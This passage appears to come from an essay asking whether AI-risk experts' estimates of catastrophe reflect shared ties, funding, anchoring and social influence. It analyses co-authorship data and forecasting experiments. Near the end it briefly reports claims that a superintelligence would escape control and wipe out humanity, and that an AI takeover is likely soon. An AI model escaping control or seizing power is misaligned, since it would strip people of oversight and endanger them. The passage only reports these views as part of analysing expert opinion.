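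The ties extend to money and family. Forlini notes that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky cofounded Open Philanthropy, a funder aligned with effective altruism that is now called Coefficient Giving, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. LeCun, who calls effective altruism "super toxic", says that people in AI safety usually have an agenda to push. Dario Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its employees hold diverse views. Married people can still disagree, and LeCun has his own company to promote, which may bias his criticism.

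Funding could discourage dissent even if no funder intended it to. After Cremer and Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, they wrote that senior scholars had told them privately that people who criticised leading effective altruists might lose their grants. This is two critics' account of private conversations, and they did publish their criticism. But in a field with few funders, fear of losing a grant might be enough to keep some people quiet.

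### The gap between AI safety and AI ethics

Competent outsiders with a different view of AI are not hard to find. Researchers in *AI ethics* study harms that AI is already doing, such as unfair treatment of minorities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, contrast them with safety researchers. The two fields differ in what Hong and Page call perspective, since safety researchers often blame a system's failure on a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers blame the institutions and inequalities around it. They also differ in heuristic, since safety researchers attack a system to see how it breaks, while ethics researchers audit it for hidden biases.

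To find out how much AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed according to the keywords in their papers, and dropped authors with only one paper. Among the remaining authors, 83.1% of co-authorships were between people in the same field.

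That figure overstates how separate the fields are because it appears to leave out the 2,328 mixed authors, who had worked on both subjects and made up 51% of the sample. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were within their own field. If we ignore mixed authors, these percentages imply that for every 1,000 collaborations within safety there were about 773 within ethics and 361 between the two. Collaborations within a field would then be 1,773 out of 2,134, or 83.1%. The three published figures are therefore consistent without any collaborations involving mixed authors.

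Authors who stuck to either safety or ethics collaborated within their own field more than they would have if they had chosen co-authors without regard to field, in which case the share would have been about half. The chains of co-authors connecting the two fields were also longer than chance would predict. In the actual network, 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

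They also argue that the connection between the two fields depends on a handful of people. Of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, 58% ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. But the figure was still 52.9% when the field labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration arises because a few authors have far more collaborators than everyone else, not because of the divide between the fields.

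Conference papers miss much of what AI safety researchers write, because it appears in company reports and on forums. Co-authorship also doesn't show who reads whom. The network includes many people who are not AI safety researchers in the usual sense, since someone can publish on a technical safety topic without considering preventing catastrophe their main work.

### How ties could make experts alike

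People may join the AI safety field because they are already worried about AI. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 computer science students are worried. If 5% of them go into AI safety and only 0.1% of the others do, the field gains 50 worried recruits and 9 unworried ones. About 85% of the recruits are worried, compared with 10% of the students, even though nobody was persuaded to worry.

Temperament could have a similar effect. A reader of the Institute's announcement pointed out that spending months on a forecasting tournament was a much stranger choice for a specialist than for a superforecaster. The specialists who took part may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end the world. The reader also guessed that anxious people are more inclined to see the world as dangerous, which would help explain why participants who gave high estimates of AI risk also gave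 high estimates of biological and nuclear risk. The reader suggested using personality tests to check.

Experts in the same circle also read the same texts and may *anchor* on the numbers in them, which means starting from a published figure and not moving far enough from it. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them 5%. The AI specialists' first median for extinction by 2100 was 6%. This looks like anchoring, but the superforecasters had the same material and their first median was 0.5%, so the list can't by itself explain the twelvefold difference. Superforecasters may be better at resisting anchors, or many specialists may have known the estimates and the arguments behind them long before the tournament.

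Anchors can lower estimates as well as raise them. One participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that many others had treated Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates as the most alarming available and didn't want to seem even crazier by going higher.

Hinton says he gives his 10% to 20% figure only to convey that the danger is serious, not to predict anything. He explains that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. Forecasters who start from his figure because he is a great scientist are treating it as more precise than he claims.

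Experts also influence one another's views. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, both the sceptics and the concerned participants expected to learn something if people they trusted changed their minds. This is sensible when the trusted person has seen new evidence. But if one researcher becomes more worried because of a new experiment, and nineteen colleagues become more worried because she did, a survey will show twenty experts who are more worried on the basis of a single experiment.

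A field could become uniform in all these ways even if it admitted everyone who applied, so these influences are distinct from the selection on ability that Hong and Page describe.

### When people see each other's estimates

Experiments have given mixed results on whether seeing other people's answers does harm. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), 144 people answered each factual question five times. Some of them learned between rounds what others had answered, while a control group did not. Those who saw others' estimates gave increasingly similar answers, but the group's average came no closer to the truth. They also became more confident without good reason.

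Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* that when everyone in a network had similar influence, the average estimate became more accurate even as people's estimates converged. When one central person had most of the influence, the average was more likely to get worse.

A small example shows how the same habit of listening to others can help, hurt or make no difference. Three forecasters put a risk at 8%, 3% and 1%, and the right answer is 10%. Anyone who revises moves their estimate halfway towards the one they see.

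| Who revises | New estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8%, 3%, 1% | 4% |
| Everyone, after seeing the average | 6%, 3.5%, 2.5% | 4% |
| Everyone except the most accurate forecaster, after seeing the average | 8%, 3.5%, 2.5% | 4.7% |
| Everyone except the least accurate forecaster, after seeing only her estimate | 4.5%, 2%, 1% | 2.5% |
| Everyone except the most accurate forecaster, after seeing only her estimate | 8%, 5.5%, 4.5% | 6% |

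When everyone revises equally, the estimates converge and the average stays the same, much as in the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues. The average improves if the most accurate people revise least, which is how Becker and colleagues explain their result. With one central person, whether the average improves depends on whether she is closer to the truth than the rest.

A field in which many people start from Ord's book or Carlsmith's six claims is somewhat centralised in this way. Whether that does harm depends on how accurate Ord and Carlsmith are, which nobody can check for a catastrophe that may never happen. It is also unclear whether the people who are right would stick to their estimates. People who are sure of a city's population have often looked it up, but confidence about AI catastrophe may only reflect strong convictions. Both experiments concerned numerical estimates, so we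 can't learn from them whether people who talk a lot also come to use the same methods.

Specialists and superforecasters in the tournament saw each other's forecasts for months, but their views barely converged. One participant suspected that strong team identities had made both groups more stubborn. People may follow the views of their own circle and resist everyone else's, which would make each group more uniform and sustain the disagreement between them.

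### Evidence, newcomers and the sceptics' own circles

Experts in the same circle can also agree because the evidence is good. Chemists who trained together all accept the periodic table, for example, because the evidence for it is strong. One test is whether outsiders who look into the matter come to agree. By 2026, superforecasters had moved much closer to the experts' view of the pace and importance of AI, which suggests that the experts' earlier view of AI progress was not mere groupthink. There is no such evidence yet for the experts' views on catastrophe.

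Another reader of the Institute's announcement noted that estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe from Samotsvety, a forecasting team, and Metaculus, a forecasting website, were both higher than the average superforecaster's. Both have strong recent records. The reader conceded that the sample was very small and that community ties could be distorting it. When good forecasters also belong to the community, it is hard to tell whether their estimates reflect their skill or their ties.

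The AI safety field has also taken in many new people. Of the 9,634 authors in Roytburg and Miller's data who wrote only about safety, 87% had just one paper. Some of them must be students or visitors from other fields, who are less likely to depend on safety funders and on friendships within the field. But newcomers make the field's methods more diverse only if they bring some of their own, and those who arrive through the same few fellowships and learn from the same reading lists may just adopt the established way of thinking.

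AI safety researchers often argue with one another. Some try to give AI systems the right goals, others look for ways to restrain systems whose goals might be wrong, and others study the inner workings of neural networks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and wipe out humanity, which makes most of this research look hopeless.

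They also disagree about timing. Shivaune Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. When Hinton discusses extinction, he talks about the coming decades. These disputes show that the field tolerates disagreement about important issues. But people who argue over how to control a powerful AI system may all be neglecting what its owners would do with it, which Carlsmith's six claims also leave out.

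If friendships and funding are reasons to doubt the worried experts, they are also reasons to doubt the sceptics. Most superforecasters come from the elite teams of a single tournament. Some prominent sceptics in industry also have money at stake. Jensen Huang, who has complained that Hinton's number isn't based on science or research, runs Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers. LeCun needs investors and customers who aren't afraid of AI.

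Mixing people from two circles can still help a lot. If the errors within a circle have a correlation of 0.5, averaging its forecasts can't cut the squared error below half of a typical individual's, however many people take part. Averaging twenty forecasts from each of two such circles cuts it to 26% of the individual's, if the two circles' errors are unrelated. Forecasts of the speed of AI progress didn't meet this condition, because specialists and superforecasters both underestimated it.
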